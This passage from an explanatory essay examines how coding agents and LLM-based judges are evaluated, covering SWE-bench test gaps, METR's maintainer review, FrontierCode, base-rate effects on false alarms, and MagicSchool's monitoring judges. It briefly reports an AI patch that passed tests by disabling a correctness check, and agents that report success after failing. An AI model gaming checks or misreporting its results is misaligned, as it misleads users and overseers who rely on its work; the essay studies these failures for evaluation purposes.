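The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the patch. An agent that forgot the documentation might add it if asked. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as a limit on what the models can do, and suspects that better prompts would prevent many of them. A fairer comparison would measure how long agents and people take to get a patch accepted. But the single attempt doesn't affect the finding about tests, since a developer who merged every patch that passed them would still merge many that need more work.

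Reviewers' decisions also depend on more than the quality of the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied patches meant to make software faster and found that projects merged 41% of those written by agents and 80% of those written by people. But many people merged their own patches. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' patches and 35% of the human ones, so the raw merge rates are poor evidence that reviewers prefer human work.

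Reviewers can also approve code that a suitable test would have rejected. When the researchers measured 30 of the merged patches, 18 delivered the promised speedup, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. METR's maintainers may have made similar mistakes, because they had to review the code without running the projects' usual automated checks.

### What tests leave out

Once someone has written a test, a computer can run it on any number of patches with almost no extra work. The same code nearly always gets the same result, and how confident or attractive the code looks doesn't affect that result. But a test covers only behaviour that its author thought of and could express as an input and an expected result, so it can't show whether the next developer will understand the code.

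Even the behaviour of the code is only partly tested. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches that three AI agents had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

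They then had a language model write new tests designed to make each AI patch behave differently from the human one. The tests exposed a difference in 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were definitely wrong. They estimated from these results that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

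In one case, a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates whenever a certain setting was on. The AI patch turned off the check under that setting. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, but the program would now accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

The maintainers in METR's study rejected far more than 11%. The two studies covered different models and projects, but the gap suggests that many of the maintainers' objections were about something other than incorrect behaviour.

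Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model often failed. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flaws in the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. For instance, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

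METR found this problem in only one of the 27 tasks where maintainers reviewed patches that had failed. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed and METR did not choose its 27 tasks at random.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after five engineers had reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests that reject valid solutions, and others have weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

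Stricter tests accept fewer incorrect solutions but can reject more correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. But the project's researchers first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests required details specific to the human solution.

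### Adding reviewers' standards to the tests

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that checks more of what maintainers want (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers define what they would require before merging a patch. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, other automated checks limit which files the agent may change, and a language model grades qualities such as readability. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. This check is useful because in *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests that came with 17 of 28 merged patches passed even without the fix.

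A patch that misses any essential requirement scores zero. When Cognition launched the benchmark in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In one task, Claude had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program, but it used the function only for the first line of longer warnings and printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line of each longer warning would go to the new destination.

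Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, or over 6,000 hours in total, but they don't have to review each new model's patches. Cognition says that FrontierCode has far fewer grading errors than other benchmarks. Cognition bases this claim on its own analysis of agents' attempts, not on a blind maintainer review like METR's.

### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

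The problems METR's reviewers looked for were common. In a finished product that a company monitors, serious failures may be very rare, and most of a check's flags can then be wrong even if the check is accurate.

Suppose one in 10,000 outputs is a failure, and a check catches every failure but also flags 1% of good outputs. Out of a million outputs, 100 are failures and 999,900 are good. The check flags all 100 failures and 9,999 good outputs, so only 100 of its 10,099 flags are right, or about one in 100. It still agrees with people on 99% of outputs, though a check that never flagged anything would agree with them on 99.99%.

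The table shows how a check's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls as failures become rarer if its error rates stay the same.

| Failures among all outputs | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

When one output in 10,000 is a failure, a check can reach 50% precision only if it wrongly flags no more than about one good output in 10,000.

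People often overlook this effect, an error statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) illustrates it with a similar example about a medical test, credited to Axelsson. The paper's system for detecting malicious computer commands also produced many more false alarms than the researchers expected.

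Language models often make more errors than the check in this example. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that look for made-up references in academic papers. If 2% of references are made up, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, which implies it was about twice as likely to flag a made-up reference as a real one.

A language model may not be the best tool for detecting when an agent reports success but has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared detection methods that could each flag 10% of the agents' runs. The best language-model judge caught 13% of the false reports, barely more than random flagging would. A small conventional classifier caught 72%, and half of its flags were correct.

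### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for teachers and students, such as lesson planners and chatbots. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced false alarms from 21 automated judges that monitor these tools. Each judge checks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise, a maths error or a poor response to a student in crisis. The judges only flag responses for analysts to read, while a separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

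Over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 of 2.5 million verdicts as failures. A second language model checked these flags and did not confirm 94% of them. Some of the unconfirmed flags may have been correct, because the second model makes mistakes too. But the judges were also unstable. After a supplier upgraded the model behind one of them, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become worse.

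Rohlfs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer 2,482 artificial requests, most of them designed to be difficult. The judges raised 4,002 flags on these answers, and a review confirmed only 24, or 0.6%. The team then made three changes.

First, most of the judges now grade each response up to five times and flag it only if it fails every run. Grading stops at the first pass, so most responses still need only about one run. Second, the team chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked best for many judgments about tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 for checking maths and structure.

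Third, the team softened many rubrics so that a judge flags a response only if the failure is unambiguous or dominates the response. Under the old rubric for excessive praise, three phrases of praise were enough to fail a response, even if it also gave the student specific corrections. Under the new rubric, a response fails only if it contains at least five such phrases and they crowd out the teaching.

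The team also wrote 570 responses with obvious, severe failures to check that the judges would still catch them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 answers | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed on review | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |
| Planted failures caught, by judge | 73% to 100% | 100% |

The team did not test each change separately, but judging from its records, the rubrics seem to have mattered most. For three of the judges, running the same model three times instead of once reduced flags by only about 40%. If the false flags had been random, the extra runs would have removed nearly all of them, because a judge that wrongly flags 2% of good responses at random would flag fewer than 1 in 100,000 of them three times in a row. These judges were making many of the same mistakes on every run.

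Reviewers used fixed rules to dismiss some of the original flags but checked all 88 later ones by hand, so the two precision figures are not strictly comparable. The difference between the figures is far too large for the change in method to explain all of it. A bigger concern is that the team tuned the judges on the same answers it used to measure them, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new answers.

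Precision may also differ in everyday use. The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on the test answers, of which 43 were confirmed failures and 45 were false alarms. If real failures were ten times rarer in ordinary conversations and the false alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 9%. But the false alarm rate might also fall, because the test requests were unusually difficult.

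### Fewer false alarms can mean more missed failures

A more lenient rubric reduces false alarms partly by changing what counts as a failure. MagicSchool's judge for shallow answers flagged 55% of the test answers before the changes and 0.12% afterwards. Flagging so few makes sense if analysts only have time for the worst cases, but some of the unflagged answers may still have been less thorough than a teacher would want.

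*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes a system that writes questions about a telecoms company's customers, along with database queries that should answer them. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each query matched its question. Two of the researchers graded 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged. They found that 192 were good, including 148 that the judge had flagged.

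Cohen's kappa between the judge and the researchers was 0.04 on these queries. It was 0.42 on a random sample of 200 other queries, so reviewing mostly flagged items made the judge look worse than it was on typical queries.

About two thirds of the false flags had the same cause. The judge's prompt included the first few rows of each query's results, which sometimes contained the customer grades "E" and "z". The judge treated only grades A to D as valid and rejected the query, although both codes were legitimate and the question didn't exclude them. The researchers tried removing the results from the prompt, and separately tried a newer model with the original prompt.

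| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini without results | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good queries wrongly flagged | 77% | 7% | 5% |
| Bad queries missed | 14% | 60% | 36% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Removing the results nearly eliminated the false alarms, but the judge then missed most of the bad queries. The newer model did better on both false alarms and missed queries, though it still missed more bad queries than the original judge. Two stronger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7, reached a kappa of just over 0.7.

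For important work, Liu and colleagues now use three of the stronger models and accept a verdict only if all three agree. People decide the remaining cases, about 10%. MagicSchool also records responses when its repeated runs disagree, but gives them a lower priority.

### What planted failures cannot show

MagicSchool's planted failures show that the softer judges still catch obvious cases, but provide little evidence about subtler ones. Rohlfs and colleagues kept a planted case only if human reviewers and several language models agreed that it was a clear failure. They also rejected any version of the most safety-critical judges that missed one, so those judges' perfect scores partly reflect how they were selected. Some judges were tested on only 12 planted cases, and catching all 12 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

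Requiring several runs to agree has little effect on the detection of obvious failures but can hide borderline ones. If a judge recognises an obvious failure 99.9% of the time, and its runs are independent, all five of five runs will catch it 99.5% of the time. If it recognises a subtler failure 80% of the time, all five will catch it only 33% of the time. A test containing only obvious failures would not show this loss.

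Planted failures also can't reveal a problem that nobody thought of. Suppose a chatbot gives simpler explanations to students whose English is imperfect, even when they could follow harder ones. Each response might look fine on its own, so a judge that reads one response at a time would pass them all. If nobody thought to plant this kind of failure, the judge could catch every planted failure and still miss this one.

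MagicSchool relies on reports from users to find new kinds of failure. It could also have people read a random sample of responses that no judge had flagged, but this takes a lot of time when failures are rare. If reviewers read 3,000 such responses and found nothing wrong, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 were failures. They would have to read about 30,000 responses to lower that limit to one in 10,000, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.
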